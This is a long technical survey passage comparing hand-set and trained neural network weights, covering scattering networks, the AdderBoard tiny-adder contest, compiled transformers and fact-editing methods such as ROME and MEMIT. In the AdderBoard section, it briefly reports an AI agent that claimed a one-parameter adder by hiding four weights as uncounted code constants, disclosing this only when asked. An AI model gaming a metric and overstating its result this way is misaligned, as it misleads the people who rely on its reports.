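Before 2012, most systems for recognising objects in photographs started from features that people had designed. SIFT, from 1999, divides the area around a distinctive point into 16 squares and records how strongly the brightness changes in eight directions within each square, giving 128 numbers. HOG, from 2005, applies a similar idea across a whole window of the image and became popular for detecting pedestrians. In both cases, a trained classifier then used the numbers to decide what the picture showed.

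AlexNet, a neural network that learned its own filters, won the 2012 contest on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, by a wide margin. A filter is a small grid of weights that slides across an image and responds wherever the image matches its pattern. Sutton's essay describes SIFT and similar ideas as discarded.

Another hand-designed vision system is much closer to a network with hand-set weights. *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks* (Bruna and Mallat, 2012) describes a network whose filters come from a formula, and only the classifier at the end learns from data. Each filter is a wavelet, a small wave pattern that fades out at the edges and responds to stripes of a particular width and direction. The network takes the size of each response, ignoring its sign, and averages it over an area, so that a small shift in the image changes little. The first layer's output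 resembles SIFT, and a second layer of wavelets recovers some of the detail lost in averaging.

The table compares the accuracy of fixed wavelets and learned filters. The digit figures come from *PCANet* (2014) and the others from *Scaling the Scattering Transform* (2017).

| Images | What sits on top of the wavelets | Fixed wavelets | Learned filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | A classifier | 99.57% | 99.55% |
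| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | A classifier | 82.3% | 92.4% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | A trained network | 93.1% | 92.4% |
| ImageNet photographs | A trained 10-layer network | 68.7% | 68.9% |

The difference on digits is only two of the 10,000 test images. The test is also easy. *PCANet* introduces a network with random filters that got 99.37%. Textures are a better example of success. The CUReT collection has photographs of 61 materials in different poses and lighting, and Bruna and Mallat reported state-of-the-art results on textures as well as digits. *Classification with Invariant Scattering Representations* (2011) explains that the method suits textures because a texture is statistically the same everywhere, so averaging over a large area removes random variation without losing what identifies the material.

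On ordinary photographs, fixed wavelets could replace a network's first layers but not the rest. *Generic Deep Networks with Wavelet Scattering* (2013) found that two layers of wavelets were about as accurate on the Caltech object collections as two layers trained on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, however, wavelets followed only by a classifier scored ten points below a fully trained network, and they caught up when a trained network replaced the classifier. The ImageNet comparison also used a small learned network with 18 layers. AlexNet reached 56.9% and a 200-layer network reached 78.3%.

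Researchers had used mathematics to find a good family of filters, called wavelets, but they still needed training data to choose among them. In *Parametric Scattering Networks* (2021), the filters remained wavelets, but training could adjust properties such as their width and direction. On CIFAR-10, the adjusted wavelets did better than the fixed ones with every amount of training data tested. Doubling the number of filters from 8 to 16 per scale improved results when training could adjust the filters and worsened them when it couldn't.

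*Structured Receptive Fields in CNNs* (2016) gives a plausible reason for this pattern. Designers can build in knowledge of which changes to an image leave its meaning the same. This works well when they know those changes exactly, as with shifts and rotations, but in many applications nobody does. Fixed filters are most useful when data is scarce, because the network has less to learn. *Scaling the Scattering Transform* found that on small data sets, networks with fixed wavelets at the front did substantially better than similar networks that learned everything.

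### Where the human knowledge went

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that human ingenuity had moved to other parts of the work. People design the architecture and collect and label the examples. Brooks called it sleight of hand to leave this out. His main example was convolution, which uses the same filter everywhere in an image. People built it in because an object can appear anywhere.

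In convolution, the designer requires a filter to use the same weights at every position. A 3 × 3 filter covering 10,000 positions would need 90,000 weights if each position had its own, but sharing them leaves only nine for training to find. Brooks thought that making a network learn this equality from data would increase the computation needed for training by many orders of magnitude. Sutton acknowledges in his essay that modern vision networks use convolution, so he and Brooks agree on the facts but differ about how much they matter.

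Brooks also wanted designers to build in colour constancy, the ability to recognise a colour under different lighting. He mentioned a network that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a speed limit sign, a mistake people don't make because they know stop signs are red. He argued that collecting enough labelled images to teach a network colour constancy builds in knowledge just as much as designing it in does.

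His reply is a good objection to the view that understanding is useless. But in all his examples of success, people design the training recipe and training determines the weights, so the examples don't show that a designer should choose the weights directly. As one reader commented on the post, built-in knowledge has to rule out wrong solutions without also ruling out right ones. Convolution does this for images. The 2023 version of Stockfish no longer needed most of what experts had written about the value of a position.

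Sutton's view of language models partly resembles Brooks's. In September 2025, he told Patel that it was an open question whether they were an example of the bitter lesson. They use enormous amounts of computation, but they are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge", since people wrote the text they learn from. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. He also credited researchers when networks generalise well, because in his view gradient-based training finds a solution to the examples it has seen but does nothing to make that solution generalise.

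If Sutton is right about language models, people may be relying on human text for too long. That would be a reason to change the training data, but the weights would still come from training.

### Only human designers

Every designer in this record was human. Learning may beat design whoever the designer is, or human designers may have been too weak, for instance because nobody can weigh 8,000 chess features against each other. Either would explain equally well why trained evaluations replaced hand-written ones and why trained filters beat SIFT, so more examples of this kind would not settle whether learning would also beat a superhuman designer.

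Fixed wavelets did best where the theory was most exact, as one would expect if the problem had been the designers' weak understanding. The pawn-shelter error also looks like a human limitation. But training improved the wavelets even though their designers understood them very well.

The choice of examples is biased too. Nielsen pointed out that nobody uses deep learning to build a pocket calculator or an operating system, and that human insight has brought far more progress in factoring large numbers than faster hardware has. He thought that excluding such cases because they aren't AI problems came close to defining AI as whatever designers find difficult. Under that definition, a history of AI would leave out many of the cases in which design worked better.

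Separating the two explanations would require varying the designer's ability. This could be done in chess, with AI systems that write programs as the designers. Each would write the weights of an evaluation network of the same size and speed as Stockfish's, without fitting them to scored positions or playing test games. The compute it used for thinking would count towards its total. If human designers were merely too weak, the Elo gap between the hand-set and trained networks should shrink as the designers improve, and should eventually close with no more compute than training uses. If learning is better however good the designer is, the gap should remain when both methods use the same compute.

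That limit would be hard to meet. The tools released with Stockfish 14 could train a good network in a couple of hours, although evaluating the billions of training positions took further computation. But chess gives the designer an unusual advantage, because the rules alone determine the value of every position and no outside facts are needed. Failure at chess would therefore be strong evidence against hand-set weights, while success would be weaker evidence that they could work for vision or language, where the designer would still have to get most of the content from data.

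## Hand-set and trained weights compared on the same task

In chess, nobody can say exactly what makes a position good, so a weak hand-set evaluation may only show that its designers didn't understand the game well enough. Addition avoids this problem because every designer knows the method, so the comparison tests only how well design and training each turn it into weights.

AdderBoard, a contest run by the machine learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos, compares hand-set and trained weights on the task of adding two 10-digit numbers. It began in early 2026, when he asked two AI coding agents to train the smallest transformer that could do this with at least 99% accuracy. Anthropic's Claude Code produced one with 6,080 parameters, and OpenAI's Codex produced one with 1,644. (A parameter here is a weight that counts towards the score.) He then invited others to make a smaller one.

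### The rules of AdderBoard

A transformer is the kind of network behind most language models. It reads a sequence of tokens, here mostly digits, and predicts the next one. In an attention layer, each position takes a weighted average of information from itself and earlier positions. A small network much like the one with four weights then processes the result. To add two numbers, the transformer predicts the answer one digit at a time, adding each digit to its input before predicting the next.

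Each entry is tested on 10,000 random pairs of numbers and ten edge cases, such as sums in which a carry runs through every column. The surrounding code has to be generic, so it can't pair up digits or track the carry. As a rule of thumb, the same code should be able to do a different task with different weights.

Trained entries must learn their weights from data, using an algorithm that would also work on other problems. In hand-coded entries, people set the weights analytically. In both categories, entries with fewer parameters rank higher. A weight that appears in several places counts once, and fixed signals that mark each digit's position don't count.

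In the April 2026 leaderboard, the smallest hand-coded entry had 10 parameters and the smallest trained entry had 62. Both passed every test. The trained record was already slightly out of date, because *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) had described a 57-parameter trained adder in March. Papailiopoulos explains the gap by saying that hand-coded weights don't have to be ones that gradient-based training can find.

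### How a hand-set adder works

*MLX 343 param qwen3 adder*, by the programmer N8python, lists every weight of a two-layer adder that uses the standard design of Qwen3, a family of language models from Alibaba. The adder follows the school method of addition, with numbers written backwards so that the units come first. For example, 58 is written as 85.

The network first has to line up the digits. Each number fills ten places, so the two digits of the current column are always 22 and 10 places before the latest token, and those of the previous column are 23 and 11 places before it. Qwen3 represents position by rotating the signals that attention compares, which lets the weights pick out a fixed distance. N8python chose the angles so that the first layer looks up the previous column and the second looks up the current one. In each layer, two attention heads (lookups that run in parallel) fetch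 one digit each and write to the same slot, which adds the digits together.

The network then needs to know whether the previous column produced a carry. Let a and b be the digits in that column and z the answer digit already written there. The difference d = a + b − z is 9 or 10 if there was a carry, and −1 or 0 if there wasn't. Two units convert this into a 1 or a 0:

carry = max(0, d) − max(0, d − 1)

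The second layer adds the carry to the digits of the current column to get a total t, and three units produce the answer digit:

digit = t − 10 · (max(0, t − 9) − max(0, t − 10))

The part in brackets is 1 if t is at least 10, and 0 otherwise. For 58 + 67, the units column has t = 8 + 7 = 15, so the digit is 5. In the tens column, d = 8 + 7 − 5 = 10, so there is a carry. This gives t = 5 + 6 + 1 = 12, so the digit is 2. In the hundreds column, d = 5 + 6 − 2 = 9, so there is another carry. This gives t = 1, so the digit is 1. The digits 5, 2, 1 read backwards give the answer, 125.

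The formulas use max(0, x), but Qwen3 uses a smooth curve instead, which N8python made nearly sharp with some very large weights. The weights range from about 0.00003 to 60,000. Training usually starts from small random weights and takes small steps, so it would be unlikely to reach these values.

*Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition*, whose author wrote a 36-parameter entry, describes a different design, which never computes a carry. The design starts from ALiBi, an attention method in which a token's influence shrinks by a constant factor with each step of distance. If the factor is ten, the network gets the powers of ten it needs to give each digit its place value. It can then hold the whole sum, here 125, as a single number.

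To write the answer, the network compares this number with a target for each possible digit. In the hundreds place, the targets are 50 for the digit 0, 150 for 1, 250 for 2 and so on. The closest to 125 is 150, so the network writes 1, which leaves 25. In the tens place, the target for 2 is 25, so it writes 2, which leaves 5. In the units place, the targets would be 4.5 for the digit 4 and 5.5 for 5. Both are equally close to 5, so the last digit needs a separate adjustment.

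The design needs a sum, but attention produces an average, so the author left the sum divided by the number of tokens and divided the targets by the same number. The design also has to store 11 digits in one number. The usual 32-bit format is accurate to only about seven, so the author switched to 64 bits, which are almost never used for training. The author doubted that a transformer could learn these weights, partly because the very large outputs would make training unstable, but thought it might learn something analogous. The author also acknowledged that the task is a special case, writing, "I can hand code this one but not the one for writing poetry."

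### How the trained adders shrank

The table shows some of the steps from the first trained entries to the smallest.

| Trained by | Parameters | Accuracy | Main feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, for Papailiopoulos | 6,080 | 100% | Two layers |
| Codex, for Papailiopoulos | 1,644 | 99.04% | Reads digits in pairs |
| yinglunz | 456 | 100% | Builds large tables of weights from smaller ones |
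| rezabyt | 311 | 99.999% | Does the same in a narrower network |
| tbukic | 62 | 100% | Uses the same weights for several jobs |
| Zarechnev | 57 | 100% | Uses one table of weights for three jobs |

Zarechnev worked with Anthropic's model Claude and started from another participant's 242-parameter design. One saving came from how the network represents digits. An ordinary table would need 20 weights, two for each of the ten digits. The smaller network places the digits at equal distances along the arc of a circle, so training sets only three numbers to represent them (the radius, the starting angle and the spacing).

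Inspecting the trained weights often suggested how to reduce the parameter count further. In one version, the digits could lie on an ellipse, but the two trained radii differed by only half a percent, so Zarechnev replaced the ellipse with a circle. In another, a row of three weights was close to zero and could be removed. Inspection could also mislead. Two tables of weights looked too different to share, but training with a shared table produced another solution that worked. Using one set of scaling weights throughout the network failed at 170 parameters but worked at 74. Zarechnev concluded that every idea needed testing again at each size.

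The other main improvement was in the training data. Long carries are hard for the network and very rare in random sums. A carry from the units column travels through the other nine only if the units add up to at least 10 (a 45% chance) and every other column adds up to exactly 9 (a 10% chance each), which happens in about one random sum in 2 billion. Zarechnev therefore made 80% of the early examples heavy in carries, and for the smallest networks reduced this share to zero between steps 15,000 and 45,000.

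An earlier version included fewer of these examples and removed them once accuracy was high. Accuracy then fell, the examples were added back, and the cycle repeated. Only about one run in ten learned to add under that version. With the new schedule, all three runs of a 74-parameter network succeeded. Three runs are too few to show that training had become fully reliable, and Zarechnev, who publishes the code as evindor, calls the write-up a weekend project. But the change made a large difference, and it involved only the choice of training data, with no weights set by hand.

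The trained networks found methods that people can partly explain. *67 Parameters. Perfect Addition*, an interactive guide to Zarechnev's previous version, describes how attention averages the positions of two digits on the arc. The height of the average point gives their sum, and the next part of the network checks whether the sum has reached 10. This is close to what a person would design. A larger trained adder was less tidy. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2024) found that a one-layer transformer had split the task into parallel streams, one for each digit, with different algorithms for different positions, and that it did badly on a rare kind of sum.

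A model from outside the contest helps to explain the gap in size. In *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition*, the physicist and AI researcher Ziming Liu used a network with convolution instead of attention. He estimated that about ten parameters would be enough in theory, including three that would weight neighbouring columns in the ratio 1 : 10 : 100. The version he trained had 181 parameters and learned roughly this ratio. However, he says weights of such different sizes are hard to learn, and some units can get stuck at an output of zero, as in the network with four weights. Extra units make up for this in training, but a designer doesn't need them because setting weights by hand involves no search.

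In the April tables, participants credited an AI assistant for 12 of the 19 trained entries, including the seven smallest, but for only 7 of the 21 hand-coded entries and none of the six smallest. Some participants may have used AI without listing it. The participant who built the 36-parameter adder recalled asking Claude Code for debugging help, but it fixed none of the bugs because it kept trying to correct the adder's intentional oddities.

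By October 2026, an AI agent had designed a smaller adder than any of these. *Infinity Machine* (Santhanalakshmi Ganesan, 2026) describes a research system whose agents run on Claude Sonnet 5.5. Working from the rules alone, one agent produced a 5-parameter adder in eight minutes for $1.05. The adder passed all 10,010 tests with each of three random seeds. The previous best was 10 parameters under strict counting, although someone had also claimed 6. The agents could write and run their own search programs, so the agent may not have found the weights by reasoning alone. The result does show that a designer's skill at this kind of problem can improve quickly.

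### What the number of parameters leaves out

In its next session, the same system reported an adder with a single parameter. It had turned the other four weights into constants in the program's code, which the parameter count did not include. The agents mentioned this when asked about possible objections, and Santhanalakshmi Ganesan restored the count to five.

This was an extreme case of a problem throughout the contest, which is that the parameter count depends on the counting rules. In *TinyAdder*, which contains several versions of the 36-parameter adder's code, the count is 95 if every nonzero weight counts and 36 if simple copying is free. Another version reduces the count to 9 by reusing numbers wherever possible, and its author admits that this is pushing the rules. N8python counts all 343 numbers in the Qwen3 adder, but more than half are zeros.

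The trained entries also benefit from the rules. Zarechnev's network, the smallest trained adder, represents the position of each digit with a fixed spiral whose values don't count toward the parameter total. In an earlier version, training had set the spiral's radius to 3.56 and its slope to 0.17. Zarechnev used these values as a guide and fixed them by hand at 3.5 and 0.15. A rival contest run by the investment firm Paradigm has stricter rules, which also count frozen weights and most other stored numbers, according to Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition*. Zarechnev lists ten frozen numbers, so the network's total of 57 could rise to as much as 67 under those rules.

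The tests also leave some doubt about accuracy, because they cover only a tiny fraction of the 10²⁰ possible pairs of 10-digit numbers. A network that passes 10,000 random tests could still fail on up to about 3 pairs in 10,000, at 95% confidence. People can check a hand-set adder by reasoning about each step, including the effects of rounding, but a trained adder usually has to be tested for each way it might fail.

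Adders for small numbers can be tested on every possible input. *NCPU* (2026) describes binary adders that are trained on a grid of simple cells and are not transformers. A 4-bit adder has only 256 possible input pairs. Of 13 trained 4-bit adders, 11 were correct on every pair and two failed on one pair each. Two 8-bit adders failed on 7 and 6 of 65,536 pairs. Training had found the general rule, or something very close to it, since networks trained on three or more bits also got at least 98% of the bits right with numbers of up to eight bits. But exact addition needs every bit to be right, and a designer who knows the rule can guarantee that.

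AdderBoard's main limitation as a test of the bitter-lesson argument is that it scores size, whereas the argument concerns the computation needed to reach a given ability. Zarechnev's final training run took about five minutes on one graphics chip, and the AI agent took eight minutes to design its adder. The two methods seem to have needed a similar order of computation on this task, but neither figure is complete. Zarechnev reached the final design over nine research sessions, and the agent drew on knowledge of addition and transformers that a large model had acquired in training.

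### Rewriting what training has found

Addition is unusual because people understood it long before they built neural networks. In vision, designers have sometimes had to learn the method from a trained network first. Nick Cammarata and colleagues did this in *Curve Circuits* (2021), which studies InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Some of its units respond to curves facing a particular direction. The researchers traced these units back through the earlier layers and found that the network first detects short lines, then combines those that lie along a curve. Detectors for different directions use roughly the same weights, rotated.

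The researchers then wrote replacement weights for the whole sequence by hand. Their detectors responded to curves much as the learned ones did, though not identically. This is stronger evidence for hand-set weights than an adder is, because curve detection in photographs has no exact textbook rule. But the researchers were copying a method from a trained network. A designer who has to train a network to learn what to write saves no training unless the design is also useful in other networks.

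In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023), Johannes von Oswald and colleagues first worked out a set of weights in theory, then checked whether training would produce them. Their task was in-context learning, in which a transformer reads some examples and applies the pattern to a new case without changing its weights. Each example paired an input x with an answer y that was a fixed linear function of x.

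Suppose a separate program were to learn this function. It could start with a weight of w = 0 and take one gradient step on half the average squared error. With N examples and a step size of η, the new weight is

w = (η / N) · (y₁x₁ + y₂x₂ + …)

and the prediction for a new input x is

w · x = (η / N) · (y₁(x₁ · x) + y₂(x₂ · x) + …)

The second formula has the same form as a simplified attention layer, which multiplies the new input by each earlier input (x₁ · x and so on) and uses the results to weight the earlier answers. A designer can therefore write weights that make one layer give the same prediction as a model after one step of gradient-based training. For example, if the earlier inputs 1 and 2 have answers 2 and 4, then η = 0.4 gives w = 0.2 · (2 + 8) = 2, and the layer predicts 6 for an input of 3.

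When von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of this kind on many such problems, it made almost the same predictions as the layer with constructed weights. With more layers, the trained networks did better than a construction that simply took several gradient steps. The researchers found that the trained networks were also transforming the inputs between steps, which made learning faster. They added this transformation to their construction, which then closely matched the trained networks.

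In the deeper networks, training found an improvement that the designers hadn't included, even though the mathematical problem was simple and their knowledge of gradient descent was correct. Once they understood the improvement, they could write it down themselves. A more capable designer might have thought of it without help, but the experiment can't show whether that would have taken less computation than training the network.

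### Programs compiled into weights

Setting weights one at a time is slow, but a compiler can do it automatically. An ordinary compiler turns a program that people can read into instructions for a chip. Tracr (David Lindner and colleagues, 2023) turns programs in a small language called RASP into the weights of a transformer. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) presents a later language and compiler that can also handle loops.

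One ALTA program computes the parity of all the bits in a string. Gradient-based training does badly on parity when it has to find which bits are relevant. In the ALTA program, each position starts with its own bit, and the first position counts as finished. In each layer, the next unfinished position combines its bit with the running parity of its left neighbour and becomes finished. If the input is 1, 0, 1, the result after two layers is 1, 1, 0, and the last number is the parity of the whole string.

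The compiler gives each variable its own place in the network's internal signals. Attention fetches the neighbour's values, and the rest of the layer applies the rules. For example, if a position is unfinished, its own bit is 0, and its neighbour is finished with parity 1, the layer changes the position's parity to 1. One unit checks a rule's conditions, and its outgoing weights make the change. Every layer uses the same weights, so a longer string needs more passes through the layer but no new rules.

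Tracr represents a function of several variables as a table with an entry for every combination of values. A table for recognising 1,000 five-letter words would need 26⁵ entries, or about 12 million. ALTA needs only one rule per word, or 1,000 in total. This makes compiled networks much smaller, but the designer still has to supply the rules.

ALTA is also limited in what it can express. Shaw and colleagues point out that compiled programs occupy only a small part of the space of possible weights. The language suits exact step-by-step algorithms, but it has little support for calculating with continuous quantities and none for outputting probabilities. A language model must output probabilities for the next token, so this compiler could not produce one, however good the programmer. A better language might remove this restriction, but it would not supply the facts about the world that a language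 model needs.

The compiler is useful for studying training because it proves that good weights exist. If training fails on the same task, the network's size or design can't be the whole explanation. Shaw and colleagues suggest then training the network on the program's intermediate steps as well as its final answers. This was enough for the network to learn the intended algorithm in some cases, but in others it still failed, possibly because of a problem with the architecture, such as the way it represents positions.

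They also proved that if part of a program can be removed without changing its answers on the training examples, then some of the compiled network's weights can also change freely without affecting those answers. For example, if none of an adder's training sums contained a carry, the data would not determine the weights that detect one, though training might happen to set them correctly. A designer who knows the rule for carrying can set those weights without having seen an example.

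Training a model to track intermediate steps can greatly improve its accuracy on harder arithmetic. The University of Chicago describes an experiment in which a two-layer model failed completely at multiplication under standard training. Accuracy rose to 99% when the researchers added a second objective that rewarded the model for keeping track of running sums. The model learned to store partial products and retrieve them later, and it developed an attention head that followed all the necessary pairs of digits at once. The researchers used their knowledge of multiplication to choose what the model should track, but the mechanism for tracking it came from training.

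### Which tasks suit a designer

Hand-set weights did best on tasks with a short, exact rule that the designer already knew. They had a further advantage when important cases, such as long carries, were rare in the data, or when the rule needed weights of very different sizes. On such tasks, training needs extra examples, steps or units to find what the designer can write down.

Training did better when designers knew only part of a good method. In the in-context learning experiment, it improved on a correct design, and in InceptionV1 it supplied the design that people later copied. Training can also adapt weights to how people will use a network. *Beyond Ground States* (2026) gives an example with adders made from p-bits, which are units that switch randomly between 0 and 1. Each adder's energy function makes some combinations of bits more likely than others. Such an adder can also run backwards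 to find two numbers that produce a given sum.

The experiment compared a learned energy function with the canonical one. When the adder ran backwards, the learned version needed fewer updates at every size from 6 to 32 bits. For ordinary addition, it needed 1.07 times as many updates as the canonical version at 6 bits and 2.12 times as many at 32. The best network therefore also depended on which way the adder would run, so knowing the rule for addition was not enough to determine it.

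Tasks with short, exact rules are also easy for ordinary software, so hand-set weights are worth adding to a larger network mainly for operations that it performs too often to call a tool each time. The designer would then have to connect the new weights to the rest of the network. For an adder, this would require finding out how the trained network already represents digits, whereas AdderBoard's designers could choose the representation themselves.

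## Editing a trained model compared with training it further

A designer who can't write a whole network might still improve a trained one by changing selected weights. Most research on such edits concerns single facts in language models, because facts are easy to test. After an edit, the model should give the new answer however someone words the question, and its other answers should stay the same. Fine-tuning can make the same change, so researchers can compare the two methods directly.

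### How ROME changes a fact

Many current editing methods descend from ROME, or Rank-One Model Editing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first looked for where a model recalls a fact. GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". The researchers added random noise to the signals for "Space Needle", which usually made the model lose the answer. They then reran the model with one internal signal restored to its original value, and repeated this for every position and layer. If restoring a signal brought "Seattle" back, that signal helped the model recall the fact.

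Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the model's original answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single signal in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came from the layer's feed-forward network, which processes each position after attention.

Meng and colleagues treated the last matrix of weights in that small network as a key-value store. The key k is a list of numbers that represents the subject, and the value v is a list that represents what the model knows about it. Multiplying the weights W by the key gives the value, so Wk = v. To change a fact, ROME keeps the key and alters the weights so that they return a new value:

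new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The term v − Wk is the difference between the value the editor wants and the value the layer currently returns. C, which the researchers estimated from Wikipedia, summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text and steers the change towards weights that such text uses less. The added matrix has rank one, meaning that it is one column of numbers multiplied by one row.

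Suppose keys have only two numbers, values have one, and W = (3, 5). The key (1, 0) then retrieves 3 and the key (0, 1) retrieves 5. The new fact's key, (1, 1), retrieves 3 + 5 = 8 before the edit and should retrieve 10 after it. In the sample of ordinary text, (1, 0) occurs three times and (0, 1) once, so C has 3 and 1 on its diagonal and C⁻¹k = (1/3, 1). Dividing the missing 2 by 1/3 + 1 gives Λ = 1.5, so ROME adds 1.5 × (1/3, 1) = (0.5, 1.5) to W. The new weights are (3.5, 6.5), and the key (1, 1) retrieves 10.

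The edit also changed the two older values, from 3 to 3.5 and from 5 to 6.5. Adding 1 to each weight would have produced 10 as well, but the total squared error over the four occurrences in the sample would have been 4 instead of 3. ROME's formula gives the smallest error of any edit that retrieves exactly 10.

### The search inside the edit

The formula is a closed-form solution, but it needs v as an input. Nobody knows how to write "is in Paris" in the model's internal code, so ROME finds v by gradient descent. It places a trial value at the chosen point in the network, measures the probability of "Paris", and adjusts the value in small steps to raise it. A penalty discourages values that change how the model represents what kind of thing the Space Needle is. The weights stay fixed until this search is over.

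ROME's successor, MEMIT, searches in the same way. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) gives settings for it that allow up to 25 gradient steps. So even this deliberate edit contains something like a tiny training run, which adjusts a list of signals instead of the weights. Designers use their understanding of the model to decide where to write and how to limit the damage, but they rely on the search to find what to write. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully understand how these lists represent attributes.

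ROME did well in tests on false statements to which the model initially gave low probability. On GPT-2 XL, it made the new answer more probable than the old one for almost every edited prompt and for 96% of reworded prompts. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the correct answer was still more probable than the new one in 75% of cases, compared with 78% before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer changed the fact just as reliably, but its figure for similar subjects was only 40%. However, edits work in only one direction. Changing the city where the model places the Space Needle doesn't change which landmark it names for Seattle.

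### Where to edit

ROME edits a middle layer because restoring signals there had the largest effect on average. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this reasoning holds for individual facts. The researchers located 652 facts in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, and found that many seemed to lie outside the layers that editing methods usually change. They then edited each fact at several layers.

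Edits to the layers where a fact seemed to be stored worked no better than edits to other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the location of the fact raised this only to 94.8%. ROME worked well at every layer tested except the last. In tests of erasing and strengthening facts, where location might matter more, location explained at most another 3.2% of the variation.

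Hase and colleagues tentatively suggest that information builds up over many layers, so an edit in one layer can override a fact stored in another. If so, a designer who finds a fact learns less than one would expect about how to change it. But the study tested a particular way of locating facts, on short English prompts. Hase and colleagues thought it unlikely that interpretability would never improve editing, and they credited the original tracing experiments with showing that the last token of the subject's name matters.

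### Thousands of edits

ROME changes one fact at a time. MEMIT, introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), spreads changes over several layers and can handle about 100 times as many edits as earlier methods. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME requires the new value to be exact, while MEMIT allows some error in it to protect the old values. In the small example, if the new fact is counted as one more occurrence alongside the four in the sample, MEMIT's approach gives weights of about 3.29 and 5.86. The new key then retrieves 9.14 instead of 10, and the older values change less than they do with ROME.

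MEMIT can calculate thousands of edits together, but corrections to a model in use arrive over time. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that when edits came one after another, GPT-J steadily lost other facts, including earlier edits. It lost about a third as many edits with MEMIT as with ROME.

The usual tests also made editing look better than it was. Before the model produced each word of an answer, they gave it the correct earlier words, and they cut the answer off at the right length. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) let models write and finish their own answers. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model repeated "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over. Single edits on one Llama model succeeded 38.5% of the time on average, compared with about 96% under the usual tests.

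ROME itself did fairly well on single edits. With that model, it succeeded on 58.5% of questions, close to fine-tuning's 61.1%, and with the newer Llama-3-8B it succeeded on 69.1%, compared with 56.0% for fine-tuning. After 1,000 successive edits, though, ROME and MEMIT succeeded on at most 0.2% of questions with any of the three models tested. Fine-tuning still succeeded on between 23% and 53%, but it too had badly damaged the models, which scored 20% or less on unrelated questions.

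*AlphaEdit* (2024) introduced a remedy that limits changes to directions that the stored keys don't use. If no stored key in the small example had used the second weight, an editor could have changed that weight without affecting any old value. AlphaEdit finds such directions in the full matrix and takes earlier edits into account. It allowed some models to take many more edits, but Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* that both AlphaEdit and MEMIT failed after about 2,000 edits made one at a time. Calculating all the edits together still worked at 10,000 edits.

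Liu and colleagues then found a way to get the same result from edits that arrive separately. Their method keeps a running summary of all the keys so far and, after each new edit, produces the weights that a single calculation over every edit would have given. On Qwen3-8B, after 10,000 edits, 91% still worked and the model scored 70.5% on a broad knowledge test, only two points lower than after 1,000. But in one of the two data sets, only 9% of unrelated prompts kept their original output. The equivalence is also exact only if edits to one layer don't alter the keys and values needed in the next.

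### Fine-tuning as the rival

*Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* (2024) had already reported that two small changes to fine-tuning let it match or beat specialised editors on large sets of facts. One was to train only on the words of the new answer instead of the whole sentence. *Fine-Tuning Done Right in Model Editing* measured the effect of the larger problem, which was training on one fact at a time. After a model had trained this way on 1,000 facts, divided into five groups, its success rate on the first group had fallen to 51%, compared with 96% on the last. With repeated passes through the whole set instead, as in ordinary training, the success rate was at least 97% on every group.

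They also tested which part of Llama-3-8B to train, trying 160 combinations of layer and component. The model could learn the new facts with nearly all of them, but the choice affected how well it handled reworded questions and how much of its general ability it kept. Training the last matrix of the feed-forward part, the kind ROME edits, was the most stable choice. This gives some support to ROME's account of where facts are stored, although they chose the layer by trial rather than by locating each fact.

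The resulting method, LocFT-BF, trains one small part of the model on all the facts together. The table shows its results after 3,000 edits from ZsRE, a set of factual questions. General ability is the average score on five other tests.

| Method | Llama-3-8B: edits that worked | Llama-3-8B: general ability | Qwen2.5-7B: edits that worked | Qwen2.5-7B: general ability | Seconds per edit (Llama-3-8B) |
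|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | – | 57.3% | – | 58.5% | – |
| MEMIT | 26.2% | 25.7% | 39.6% | 47.9% | 9.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5% | 54.7% | 2.7% | 16.3% | 12.3 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.0% | 57.0% | 98.9% | 59.1% | 0.27 |

The bitter-lesson argument is about how much computation each method needs, so the times matter most for it. Fine-tuning was about 40 times faster than the two editors that calculate their weight changes from a formula. UltraEdit, another editor, was faster still, but only 35% to 40% of its edits worked on these questions. The fine-tuning time excludes the earlier search over 160 locations, but that search need not be repeated for every model, because the best location in Qwen2.5-7B also worked in larger Qwen models.

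LocFT-BF had an advantage in this comparison because it trained on all the facts together, while its rivals faced a sequence of edits. To add a new correction, the owner has to include it in the collection and train again. The comparison also omits the newer method from Liu and colleagues, which removes much of the handicap of editing in sequence. But fine-tuning also worked at a much larger scale. After 100,000 edits, a Qwen model with 72 billion weights answered 99.8% of the edited questions correctly, and its general ability fell only from 64.8% to 62.5%. But it answered 57.6% of reworded questions correctly, so it had often learned a particular wording better than the fact itself.

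Changing weights may not be the best way to update facts. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared editors with retrieval, which looks up relevant new facts and adds them to the prompt. The model tested was trained to reason step by step, and the questions required it to draw conclusions from the new facts. The unedited model scored 4.4%, AlphaEdit raised this to 7.6%, and retrieval raised it to 45.3%. The edited model could give the new answer when asked directly, but its reasoning often went back to the old fact. Retrieval makes each answer slower because the model has more text to read.

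### Steering with interpretable features

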